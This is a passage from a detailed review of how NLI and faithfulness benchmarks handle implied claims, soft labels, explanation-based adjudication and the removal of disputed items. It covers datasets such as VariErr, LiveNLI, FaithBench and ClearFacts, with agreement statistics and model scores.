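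Soft labels can also hide plain mistakes. The article about Nicklaus reports five holes-in-one on a single day, which equalled a record. A summary credits the record to one player, Camilo Villegas, who scored two of them. Of four FaithBench annotators, one marked this sentence as benign and two as questionable. Ding and colleagues label it Fabricated, and they are right, because the record was for the day's total. This is one of four errors they chose to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common such errors are.

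Agreement fell when the soft labels were included, from an alpha of 0.748 on the clear cases to 0.679 with benign content and 0.58 with both soft labels. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the two labels is low and that they need a better classification. But annotators will tend to use a label for disputed content on the hardest cases, so the drop does not prove that the labels caused more disagreement.

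The labels preserve information that a yes-or-no label would lose. On FaithBench's passages, which were chosen to be difficult, 49 percent of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained unwanted content, which placed it fourth among ten models in October 2024. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign content, the figure rose to 84 percent and the model tied for seventh. A user who wants helpful background could therefore rank the same models differently from one who wants nothing beyond the source.

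Ding and colleagues put VeriGray's labels to a similar practical use by treating a model's label as a measure of confidence, with "Explicitly-Supported" as the highest level. With GPT-5 as the judge and web pages for reference, they could automatically accept over 60 percent of sentences, of which fewer than 4 percent were unfaithful, and leave the rest for people to check.

### Where the disagreement goes

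When a benchmark adds a label for implied claims, annotators can still disagree about whether a claim is implied or unsupported, as they could before under different labels. They can now also disagree about whether it is implied or stated.

In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two language models draw short statements from 30 sentences, and 280 people labelled each statement as factual, deducible or wrong. People often chose "factual" for a statement that a model had called deducible. They seemed to count a paraphrase as part of what the text says, while the models seemed to use "factual" only for statements close to the original wording.

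The larger disagreement was still at the lower edge. The figures below compare the majority of the human readers with one of the models, Mistral Large 2, which had also rejected some of its own statements as wrong:

| Source of the sentences | Factual or deducible? | Deducible or wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 12.7% of statements disputed | 21.1% disputed |
| COPA (short reports of events) | 5.5% disputed | 18.7% disputed |

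These disputes are between people and a model, so they are only indirect evidence of how people disagree with each other. De Santis and colleagues reported majority agreement among the readers of 83 percent for SocialIQA and 80 percent for COPA, but did not separate the two edges. The readers also rejected more statements from COPA, perhaps because its short sentences gave them less information. However, students labelled one set and paid online workers the other, which could also explain the difference.

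Specialists also disagree about whether some implicatures are plausible. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) asked two trained linguists to judge the plausibility of the implicatures in a batch of examples, nearly all of which the researchers had chosen as implicatures. The linguists agreed on 85 percent of the examples, but kappa was only 0.34 because they judged most of them plausible. A version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half gives 0.70.

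A label for claims that are likely but not certain might settle the old dispute. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "implied" this way in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, where they want to check whether the earlier steps in an AI model's reasoning support each new step. They reserve "entailment" for strong, deductive support and use "implied" for weaker support, such as the support that a patient's symptoms give to a plausible diagnosis. They cite INLI for their labels, although in INLI an implied claim is a kind of entailed claim.

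| Scheme | Labels for borderline or implied content | Likely label for "Sir James thinks it's absurd" |
|---|---|---|
| INLI | Implied | Implied if a reasonable inference is enough, otherwise neutral |
| FaithBench | Benign, questionable | Either one |
| VeriGray | Implicitly-Supported, Out-Dependent, Ambiguous | Fabricated if read strictly |
| Kohli and colleagues | Implied, meaning weakly supported | Implied |

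Only the last scheme gives both groups of Sir James's annotators a label they could readily share. Those who chose "entailed" because agreement is likely and those who chose "neutral" because it isn't certain could both call the support weak. They would still need to decide how weak the support can be before the label becomes neutral. Because Kohli and colleagues have language models assign the labels, their results don't show whether people would agree on them.

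A direct test would give two groups of untrained annotators the same naturally occurring passages and claims, with one group using the usual three labels and the other also having a label for implied claims. Researchers could then merge "stated" and "implied" in the second group's answers and check whether its members agreed more often than the first group's about which claims follow from the passages. None of these teams ran this comparison. For now, the evidence is much stronger that extra labels make annotation more informative than that they reduce disagreement.

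### Model scores with and without the extra label

Scores on INLI suggest that models also have trouble distinguishing stated from implied claims. In August 2024, GPT-4o chose the correct label out of four for 61 percent of the implied claims. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) later merged the two labels for entailed claims, so a model only had to decide whether a claim followed. GPT-4o then got 84.5 percent of the implied claims right, and GPT-4's score rose from 64.5 to 83 percent. The two tests used different prompts and examples, but the size of the gap suggests that the models had often recognized that an implied claim followed but labeled it as stated.

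| Model, in the 2025 test with merged labels | Stated claims right | Implied claims right | Neutral claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.2% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.1% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.1% | 75.9% | 93.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted the fewest implied claims of these four models but was the best at rejecting neutral ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse. Much of the difference between them could be due to strictness, as with the two experts on French law. A ranking based only on implied claims would put the more lenient model higher.

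Later models have also improved on the borderline summaries. In October 2024, the best automatic detector on FaithBench had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones) of 58 percent, where chance is 50. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini with a new judging method. On VeriGray, GPT-5 reached 82.5 percent in October 2025, or 83.6 percent with web pages to consult, but only after Ding and colleagues had removed the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. When GPT-5 had to identify those sentences, it missed most of them and usually labeled the Out-Dependent ones as supported by the document. It may have relied on background knowledge that wasn't in the document, as the golf fan did.

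The newest of these results, from July 2026, depend heavily on the type of implied claim. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognizing that "some" suggests "not all" and at inferring unstated causal links in news articles. On implicatures from real conversations, models did little or no better than chance. In one, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", implying that they play golf near their home. In many other cases, models chose the implied claim even when the researchers hid the remark or its context, so some of their correct answers may reflect what is generally likely rather than what the speaker implied.

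## Settling labels by comparing written explanations

Extra labels let annotators record that a claim is implied, but they don't show why someone chose a label. Suppose three people label the Sir James claim and each adds a sentence of explanation. One chooses "entailed" because a nod usually signals agreement, and another chooses "neutral" because it doesn't always. The third mistakes Sir James for the speaker and chooses "entailed" because "Sir James says so himself".

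"Entailed" wins by two votes to one, but the third annotator's explanation shows that they misread the passage. Without that vote the item is tied, because the first two annotators disagree, though only about how sure a reader has to be.

Adjudication is any procedure that turns conflicting labels into a final one. It can be as simple as asking one more person. In the study of French court decisions, a third expert ruled without a round of shared explanations. In explanation-based adjudication, annotators write reasons for their labels and someone judges those reasons. A designer can then remove a label that comes from a misreading and keep an equally rare one that reflects a defensible interpretation.

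### Two rounds of judgement

VariErr applies this idea to NLI. It is the dataset with four annotators whose strictness Chew and colleagues measured. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built it in *VARIERR NLI* to separate annotation errors from human label variation. The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. They labelled 500 items drawn at random from the disputed MultiNLI items that Nie and colleagues had used.

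Each annotator worked alone, could choose more than one label for an item, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each one they chose. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. The annotators also answered "I don't know" 331 times, and the researchers left those answers out of the next round.

In the second round, at least a month later, each annotator judged all 1,933 anonymous pairs, including their own, and saw every explanation for an item together. They could answer yes, no or "I don't know", and gave 7,732 judgements in total.

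An explanation passes the self-check if the annotator who wrote it answers yes. It passes the peer check if at least two of the other three annotators answer yes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of its explanations passes the self-check, so only the annotators who gave a label can rule it an error.

In one item, the passage says that "they" made little effort to convert people in Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuits' presence there. The claim is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert people. All four annotators chose contradicted, but one also chose entailed, explaining that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to a different item. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it. Without the explanation, this mistake would have looked like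 a minority reading.

Another item is about preprints, advertising inserts that a newspaper distributes. According to the passage, their price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The claim is that they can cost as much as $5.

| Annotator | Label | Explanation, in brief | Did its author accept it later? | Peers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | The passage mentions only how low the price may be | Yes | 3 of 3 |
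| 3 | Neutral | The passage does not give a maximum | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | Contradicted | The passage says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Entailed | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | No | 0 of 3 |

The self-check leaves only the label "neutral", because annotators 2 and 4 no longer accepted their own explanations. The peer check also keeps "contradicted", which annotators 3 and 4 accepted although neither had chosen it.

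Neutral seems the better answer, since "as low as" sets no upper limit. But if an insert can cost 5 cents, a price of $5 is hard to believe, and a reader who accepts probable inferences could call the claim contradicted. Annotator 2 doesn't make that argument in the explanation, so the two peers may have supplied it themselves.

### Why agreement rose

| | Explanations | Distinct labels | Labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
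|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After the self-check | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| After the peer check | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The column of distinct labels counts each label once per item, even if several annotators chose it. Of the 878 labels, 129 (15 percent) counted as errors under the self-check. Annotators withdrew 25 percent of the contradicted labels and 20 percent of the entailed ones, but only 6 percent of the neutral ones. Many items still had more than one label after either check, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues interpret as genuine variation.

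Agreement rose partly because the checks delete labels. On the newspaper item, four people began with three different labels. The self-check removed the labels of annotators 2 and 4, leaving two neutral labels and perfect agreement, but neither of those annotators said they would now choose neutral.

The problem is worse for the peer check, which removes the explanations that most colleagues reject. The remaining labels are bound to match better, so an alpha of 0.69 is weak evidence that the annotators came to agree. The rise to 0.50 is slightly stronger evidence, because the annotators withdrew their own labels. Asking all four annotators to label the items again from scratch would have been a better test.

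The definition of an error also favours popular labels. Annotators withdrew 11 percent of their own explanations. If they did so independently, a label with one explanation would become an error 11 percent of the time, but a label with two explanations only about 1 percent of the time. A reading that only one annotator noticed is therefore much more likely to be counted as an error than a shared one, even if both are equally sound.

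Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well other people and AI models could predict which labels the people who wrote them would withdraw. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A random ranking would have about 15 errors in its top 100. Ranking labels by how often peers had accepted their explanations put 47 errors in the top 100, and GPT-4's ranking, based on the same explanations, had 46. Ranking by the votes of Nie and colleagues' 100 annotators, who gave no explanations, put only 35 errors there.

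The researchers conclude that a few trained annotators can detect errors better than a large crowd. But counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label, without using the explanations, found 42 errors. When the researchers used the crowd's votes to break ties in that count, the result was slightly better than the peer judgements on average precision, which scores the whole ranking (49.8 against 46.5, with 14.7 for a random order). This is partly because the definition of an error makes rare labels more likely to be errors. Still, enough labels without explanations located the errors about as well as the explanations did, though they could not show whether someone had misread a price or mixed up two items.

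### One label for two reasons, two labels for one

Explanations from ordinary annotators contain surprisingly few plain misreadings. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) describes LiveNLI, the dataset whose attention checks careful annotators had failed. Its 48 annotators wrote 1,415 explanations for 122 MultiNLI items, at least ten per item. Only six responses, on three items, showed that the annotator had misread the sentences.

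That is less than half a percent, whereas the people who wrote explanations for VariErr withdrew 11 percent of them. Different definitions probably account for much of the gap. Jiang and colleagues counted only misread sentences, but VariErr's writers could withdraw a label for any reason, including a change of mind about how certain an inference has to be. An error rate based on explanations therefore depends heavily on what the researchers ask.

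The explanations also showed that annotators who chose the same label could disagree about why. In one item, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the claim is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradicted, one because the passage is about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because the same person might also complain about the heat.

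The first two annotators gave the same label, but the first assumed that both sentences had to be about the same season. The second and third treated summer as a separate matter and differed only over how the speaker was likely to feel about it. Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases, about 13 percent of the items, in which annotators gave the same label for very different reasons.

Annotators can also answer different questions about the same claim. One passage reports that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The claim is that he has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators asked whether his following was very large. One thought "most pundits" was enough to show that it was, and another objected that there might be only three pundits, two of whom follow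 him. Others took his following for granted and asked whether his stance on air strikes was the reason for it.

Jiang and colleagues found this kind of split in 28 of the 122 items, making it the third most common source of disagreement. The scheme that Jiang and de Marneffe built from the sentences alone had no separate category for it. The new category replaced two of theirs, small additions and high word overlap, because the explanations suggested that annotators were focusing on different parts of the claim.

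For the items that both studies classified, the categories based on explanations agreed poorly with the linguists' earlier ones (alpha = 0.30). The changed scheme may explain some of the mismatch, and only one person did the new classification. Still, the earlier counts of why annotators disagree now seem a less reliable guide to what the annotators were thinking.

The reverse also happens, as Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found when they classified the explanations in LiveNLI and VariErr. They used LiTEx, a scheme they had published the year before, which has eight kinds of reason. Six appeal to the text:

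- what a word or phrase refers to
- sentence structure
- word meaning
- what the writer implies
- a logical conflict
- the absence of any mention

The other two appeal to factual knowledge and to inferences from everyday experience. A second person classified 100 explanations from each dataset, and kappa was about 0.8 for both.

In one example, the passage describes a woman preparing dinner, and the claim is that she is making dessert. Two annotators both point out that the passage doesn't mention dessert. One chooses neutral because the passage doesn't rule out dessert, and the other chooses contradicted because dessert is a different kind of food.

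In another LiveNLI item, the passage says that an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the claim is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the passage gives no information about how plausible the hunches were. Another chose contradicted but gave much the same explanation: "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic."

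An adjudicator could settle this second dispute from the instructions. LiveNLI's annotators were supposed to choose "contradicted" for a claim that is most likely false. One annotator chose it because the passage doesn't state the claim, but that omission doesn't make the claim likely to be false and is a reason to choose "neutral". The other two annotators who chose "contradicted" gave relevant arguments. One of them reasoned that someone planning to write about a subject probably knows enough to have fairly realistic ideas.

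To see how often labels and reasons go together, Hong and colleagues compared four annotators in each dataset who had labelled the same items:

| How the four annotators labelled an item | Pairs giving the same kind of reason, LiveNLI | Pairs giving the same kind of reason, VariErr |
|---|---|---|
| All the same label | 62% | 76% |
| Three to one | 56% | 60% |
| Two to two | 60% | 56% |
| Three different labels | 54% | 50% |

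In LiveNLI, annotators who agreed on a label were hardly more likely to give the same kind of reason than annotators who disagreed. The link was clearer in VariErr. When two annotators gave the same kind of reason, they usually chose the same label, but this is partly a result of the categories, since "the passage doesn't mention it" nearly always goes with neutral.

Annotators also favoured different kinds of reasons. One person in LiveNLI relied on everyday inference in 54 percent of explanations and another in only 16 percent. If the first person is also more willing to treat a nod as agreement, the explanations would help identify them as a lenient reader, which a few labels could not do.

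### Who judges the reasons

VariErr does not require its annotators to agree. Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, argue that people making an answer key should keep working until their annotators agree. In their view, disagreement usually means that the task is badly specified, unless the researchers set out to collect different viewpoints.

In their procedure, annotators agree on the guidelines and on what the key concepts mean before they start labelling. They then label alone, compare their answers and look for the cause of each disagreement. The cause may be unclear guidelines, unequal knowledge of the subject, inconsistency by one annotator, a mistake or a difference in interpretation. For differences in interpretation, they state their reasons and "try to convince the other annotators". If a dispute leads to a major change in the guidelines,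 they may have to label everything again, because earlier agreement may have depended on the vague wording.

One team used the procedure to rate paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for evidence about his view of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Kappa was about 0.65 before the discussion and 1 after. In one dispute, an annotator had read Quine as defending a view that he mentions, but the discussion persuaded the annotator that the paragraph didn't clearly show this.

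A second team classified articles on the history of philosophy and started with a kappa of 0.71. It traced 62 percent of its disagreements to inconsistent labelling, 21 percent to unclear instructions, 10 percent to unequal expertise, 7 percent to simple mistakes, and none to differences in interpretation.

Annotators reach the final kappa of 1 by talking until nobody objects, so it is not evidence that the answers are right. The causes of disagreement are more informative, because they suggest that discussion can resolve many disputes without anyone giving up a considered view. But these annotators were academics applying defined concepts. To label the Sir James item, they would first have to write a rule for how sure a reader must be. That rule would decide the answer only by choosing one of the rival standards, and they would have to apply it to every other probable inference in the collection.

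Oortwijn and colleagues advise against letting one person, whom they call a "dictator", impose an answer. They warn that a forced decision hides the flaw in the task. In practice, designers often make the final decision. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025) built the ReCo dataset from statements in English exams for Chinese students. The exams supplied the answers, true or not true. Three experts labelled how much of the passage a reader needs in order to check each statement, and whether the statement repeats the passage, paraphrases it or requires an inference.

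All three experts gave the same labels to 53 percent of 898 items. On another 33 percent, only two agreed, and the researchers settled these by checking the experts' justifications against the passage. The items settled this way number about 298, or 38 percent of the final 776.

This is quick and suits disputes in which someone has overlooked a paraphrase, one cause of disagreement that Hwang and colleagues mention. It would help less with some implied claims. In their example, Mia wins a baking contest and starts thinking about culinary school. The statement is that her success encouraged her to consider becoming a professional baker. Two people can point to the same two sentences and still disagree about whether the win encouraged her.

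Written reasons, unlike labels, can also be combined. Filighera, Parihar and colleagues described a collection of 4,519 student and trainee answers with scores and written feedback in *Your Answer is Incorrect... Would you like to know why?* (2022). Two graders marked each of the English answers and about half of the German ones. They discussed their disagreements with a researcher, then chose one version, compromised or merged the two. If one grader noticed a missing fact and the other noticed a mistake in the explanation of a different fact, the final feedback could include both.

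Other researchers have cited Filighera and colleagues' work as an example of explanations aiding adjudication, but it didn't test their effect. Agreement between graders, measured by alpha, was 0.36 in a pilot study and later 0.91 for the English answers and 0.78 for the German ones. Filighera and colleagues introduced detailed scoring rubrics after the pilot, and the later figures compare scores the graders gave separately. The rubrics and training are therefore a more likely cause of the improvement than any comparison of written reasons.

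A language model can also compare the explanations. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues had five online workers judge whether an answer to a question about a news article was complete or missing minor, major or all relevant information. For one answer, workers disagreed about whether the gap was minor or major, although several had noticed that it left out the same point, that Sherpas might not return to work.

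GPT-4 used the article, a worker's label and explanation, and a rubric to produce a score from 0 to 100. The rubric deducts 5 to 30 points for a missing minor detail and at least 40 for a missing major one. Two workers who labeled the same omission differently could then receive similar scores.

Three experts rescored 145 of the judgements using the same rubric. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 points for a fixed conversion that gave every "minor" judgement 70 and every "major" one 30. Most of this gain came from choosing better values for each label. When Wadhwa and colleagues ignored the individual workers' explanations and gave each judgement the average GPT-4 score for its label, the difference was 8.4 points. Without the rubric, GPT-4 did worse than the fixed conversion, at 12.9 points.

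Agreement between workers did not improve overall. The method may separate a difference of opinion from a difference in how people use the labels, but it doesn't produce a single answer. It also depends on someone writing down how serious each kind of omission is.

### Explanations written by models

People are slow to write and judge explanations, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both. It ran four open-weight models from 2024, two Llama and two Qwen, on VariErr's 500 items. Each model wrote as many different explanations as it could for each possible label, then scored its own explanations from 0 to 1 for how well they supported the label. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

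Three of the four models wrote explanations for all three labels on every item, although the instructions allowed them to decline. Human annotators had used an average of 1.76 labels per item. A plausible-sounding explanation from a model is therefore poor evidence that a label is sound, and the method depends almost entirely on how the explanations are scored.

The scores were only moderately good at finding errors. When Zuo and colleagues ranked the human annotators' labels by score, the top 100 from the best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, contained 31 errors, about twice as many as expected by chance. Its average precision was 26.8, against 14.7 for a random order. The two smallest models performed close to chance.

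GPT-4 found 46 errors in its top 100 when it judged explanations that people had written. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 is a different model, but there is good reason to expect a gap. The note "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" shows that its author had no argument for "entailed". When a model writes its own defence of that label, the explanation is more sensible and no longer reveals the mistake. Newer models would probably judge explanations better, but they still wouldn't have access to the annotator's reasoning.

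Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing errors improves training data. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, first on MultiNLI and then on versions of VariErr's labels. The models then predicted how Nie and colleagues' 100 annotators had divided on 550 other items. A higher F1 score means a model is better at picking the right label, and a lower KL divergence means its predicted shares are closer to the annotators' actual shares.

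| Labels used for training | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | KL, BERT | KL, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the original labels | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Without labels that their authors rejected | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Without labels that Llama 70B rejected | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Removing the errors that people had found made both models worse, while removing those that Llama had found improved F1. Zuo and colleagues see this as a sign that model-based checking can improve a dataset. The result is weaker evidence that Llama was better than people at finding errors. The 100 votes used as the standard had not had their mistakes removed, so a model can lose points by learning from cleaner labels with fewer readings per item. Even with Llama's deletions, the predicted shares were slightly further from the real ones than with no deletions.

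### Persuasion, hindsight and cost

An annotator who reads other people's explanations may change their label. This is useful if an explanation points out the words "as low as", but less useful if the annotator only notices that nobody else chose the same label. VariErr reduces social pressure by using anonymous explanations and separate judgements. But the annotators could still see how many explanations supported each label, so annotator 2 may have given up "contradicted" for either reason.

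A fair test would show some authors only their own explanation and others the full set. Zuo and colleagues did something similar with models. Llama 70B scored its explanations 0.85 on average when shown them one at a time, and 0.65 when shown all those it had written for the item. For the largest Qwen model, the average fell from 0.83 to 0.73. Although both models gave lower scores when shown the alternatives, only Llama became better at finding errors. People may react differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that every withdrawn label was a mistake.

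People may also invent their reasons after choosing a label. Some older datasets asked workers to explain labels that others had chosen. LiveNLI and VariErr instead have the same person choose and explain, and call this "ecologically valid". But a reader who took Sir James's nod as agreement without noticing the inference may still think of a justification only when asked for one. Having to write a reason could even change the label, since "the passage doesn't say" is easy to write and leads to neutral.

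Valid minority readings are the most at risk of failing the peer check. If a is the share of trained readers who would accept an explanation, the chance that at least two of three peers accept it is 3a² − 2a³. An explanation that 90 percent would accept passes 97 percent of the time. For Sir James, 35 percent chose neutral. If the same share would accept an explanation for that label, it would pass only 28 percent of the time. Its real chances would be better, because someone who chose "entailed" could still agree that a nod may only mean "I'm listening".

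In VariErr, explanation writers and their peers differed most over neutral readings. Of the 153 neutral explanations that failed at least one check, 92 failed only the peer check, so their writers still stood by them. Some of those writers may have demanded more certainty than the instructions required, while others may have seen a possibility that their colleagues dismissed too quickly. A majority vote treats both cases the same way. Zuo and colleagues similarly worry that models could carry over cultural biases and push out minority views. They suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for people to review.

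Each VariErr annotator spent about 41 hours on the task, 26 on the first round and 15 on the second. For four people that is 164 hours, or about 20 minutes of combined work per item. At that rate, the roughly 40,000 MultiNLI pairs outside the training set would take some 13,000 hours. Covering only the 42 percent or so without five matching votes would take about 5,500 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Screening by several models could shorten the list further, but people would still have to read the reasons for the remaining items.

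## Removing disputed items or keeping every label

The average VariErr item still had 1.28 labels after annotators had judged each other's reasons. A benchmark designer can drop the items that stay disputed and score models only where people agree, as the MultiNLI team did with pairs on which no label got three votes, or keep these items with all their labels and stop requiring a model to match a single answer.

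### Screening fourteen fact-checking benchmarks

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) removed disputed items from a collection drawn from 14 benchmarks. The task for each item is to judge whether a passage supports a claim.

A language model first read each claim without its passage and discarded any that nobody could check as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", which doesn't identify the employees or the offer. "Sir James thinks it's absurd" would also have failed this test, since a reader can't tell what "it" refers to without the passage. This filter removed about 42 percent of the examples. A second filter removed another 3 percent because the claim copied the passage almost word for word. That left 1,749 items, about half of them labelled as supported.

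Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then judged every claim and explained their verdicts. At least one model contradicted the benchmark's label on 40 percent of the items. A small model checked the explanations for these items using three separate prompts. One prompt was for checking whether the explanation covered every part of the claim, another whether the reasoning led to the verdict, and the third whether each step was sound. The 344 items with an explanation that passed all three checks went on to human inspection.

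Five of the researchers inspected the items, two per item. They read the model's explanation and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable.

| The two inspectors' answers | Classification | Items | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept the reasoning and find nothing debatable | Mislabelled | 117 | Label corrected |
| Both reject the reasoning and find nothing debatable | Model error | 68 | Label unchanged |
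| Any other combination | Ambiguous | 159 | Removed |

The 159 ambiguous items, 9.1 percent of the collection, became a separate set called GrayFacts. The rest became ClearFacts, including the roughly 1,400 items that nobody inspected.

At first the inspectors agreed on only 52.4 percent of the 344 items, so Seo and colleagues reviewed 171 items to separate slips from real differences. In 65 of these, the inspectors agreed about the reasoning but only one saw a debatable point. In the other 106, one inspector accepted the reasoning and the other rejected it, but neither found anything debatable. A designer with only one inspector would have treated all 106 as clear, though a different inspector might have given about half of them the opposite label.

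The method is fairly quick. Each inspection took about four minutes, so two people would need roughly 46 hours of combined work to inspect 344 items, compared with 233 hours for all 1,749. Two inspections take about eight minutes per item, compared with about 20 for VariErr's two rounds of explanations.

### What made the items ambiguous

| Type of ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Example |
|---|---|---|
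| Contextual: the passage is incomplete or refers to something indirectly | 37.7% | The passage describes a photographer called Richardson, and the claim names Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic: the wording allows several interpretations | 29.6% | A betting company explains that its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim reports an apology |
| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact from outside the passage | 20.1% | The reader has to know that "United" and "the Red Devils" are the same football team |
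| Numerical: the answer depends on rounding | 10.1% | The passage gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim gives "around 198" |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Most of these items involve an implied claim, since the reader has to infer something beyond the wording. The betting company's tweet is the closest to the Sir James case. Someone who describes an offensive remark as a joke may be apologizing or making an excuse. Seo and colleagues assigned each item only to its main type and put indirect references in the same category as missing information, so their figures don't show how many disputes were about what a writer meant.

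The weight example shows how little it took to remove an item. Few readers would deny that 197.9 is around 198, but an item counted as ambiguous if even one inspector saw a debatable point that survived the review. A larger group would probably have voted near-unanimously on some of the 159 items.

### The effect on rankings

Seo and colleagues compared nine models before and after the cleaning, leaving out the four that had helped to find the problems. They scored the models by macro F1, which averages how well a model identifies supported claims and how well it identifies unsupported ones.

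| Model | Before cleaning (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts, original labels | Share of GrayFacts it called supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 | 56% |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 | 56% |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 | 86% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 | 84% |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 | 82% |

MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, fell from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues conclude that ambiguous and mislabelled items had hidden the advantage of larger models.

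On GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4, while coin-flipping would score about 40. The selection method is a more likely cause than the one Seo and colleagues suspect, which is that the benchmarks have different conventions for ambiguous cases. An item could enter GrayFacts only if one of the four screening models had contradicted its label, so a model that usually agrees with those four will contradict most of the labels too. Inconsistent conventions would push a model's score towards 40, not far below it.

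The same selection affects the main ranking. Cleaning removed 159 items on which a screening model had disagreed with the key, and it changed 117 labels to match a screening model's verdict. Both changes help models that judge items the way the screening models do. MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much stricter about the ambiguous items than o1 and the two R1 models. They gained 7.8 and 10 points from the cleaning, while the other three gained 12 to 13.

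MiniCheck may still be the weaker model, since it did clearly worse than o1 on the cleaned items from two multi-step reasoning benchmarks. But a ranking that depends on which models screened the test is weak evidence of how much the original errors distorted the results.

### Which way the corrections went

Seo and colleagues told the screening models in their prompt that a claim doesn't have to be stated if the passage "strongly" implies it. The inspectors also had instructions to count a claim as supported if the passage implied it. If the original annotators applied a stricter standard, some of the 117 "mislabelled" items were correct by that standard.

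More corrections changed labels from "unsupported" to "supported" than the reverse. The number of supported items rose from 876 to 897, even though some may have been removed as ambiguous, while the number of unsupported items fell from 873 to 693. For the supported group to grow by 21, at least 69 of the 117 corrections must have been from "unsupported" to "supported".

The true number is probably higher. o1 labeled 136 of the 159 ambiguous items "supported" and still scored only 9.4, which is possible only if at least three quarters of them were originally labeled "unsupported". Combined with the changes in the two groups, this implies that about 72 to 89 of the corrections, or 62 to 76 percent, were towards "supported".

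One set of news summaries began with 47 supported and 47 unsupported items and ended with 62 supported, 21 unsupported and 12 removed.

Many of these corrections may be right. An annotator who overlooks a sentence in a long document will wrongly mark a claim as unsupported, and a model can find that sentence. But the inspectors read a model's argument before judging each claim, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. A better test would have new annotators label the 117 items without seeing any argument, once under the original instructions and once under the more lenient ones.

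The models' verdicts on ambiguous items also depended on the prompt. Seo and colleagues tried a second prompt that included nine worked examples and told models to answer "not attributable" if any information was missing from the document. With this prompt, the number of GrayFacts items that o1 labeled as supported fell from 136 to 96, while its score on ClearFacts rose from 85.4 to 88.7. The examples, as well as the stricter instruction, may have contributed to both changes.

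### Benchmarks that allow a perfect score

When models reach 90 or 95 percent on a benchmark, researchers often assume that the remaining mistakes are in the answer key and move on to a harder test. To test this assumption, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks, aiming for tests on which a reliable model could score 100 percent. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

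They gave each question to several leading models of January 2025 and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and dropped questions that contradicted themselves, allowed several plausible answers or lacked necessary information.

Three of the benchmarks test reading comprehension. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one text, SQuAD2.0 adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, and DROP's questions require operations such as counting or ordering events.

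| Benchmark | Questions checked | Dropped | Answers corrected | Kept | Share of models' errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 184 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 164 | 82% |
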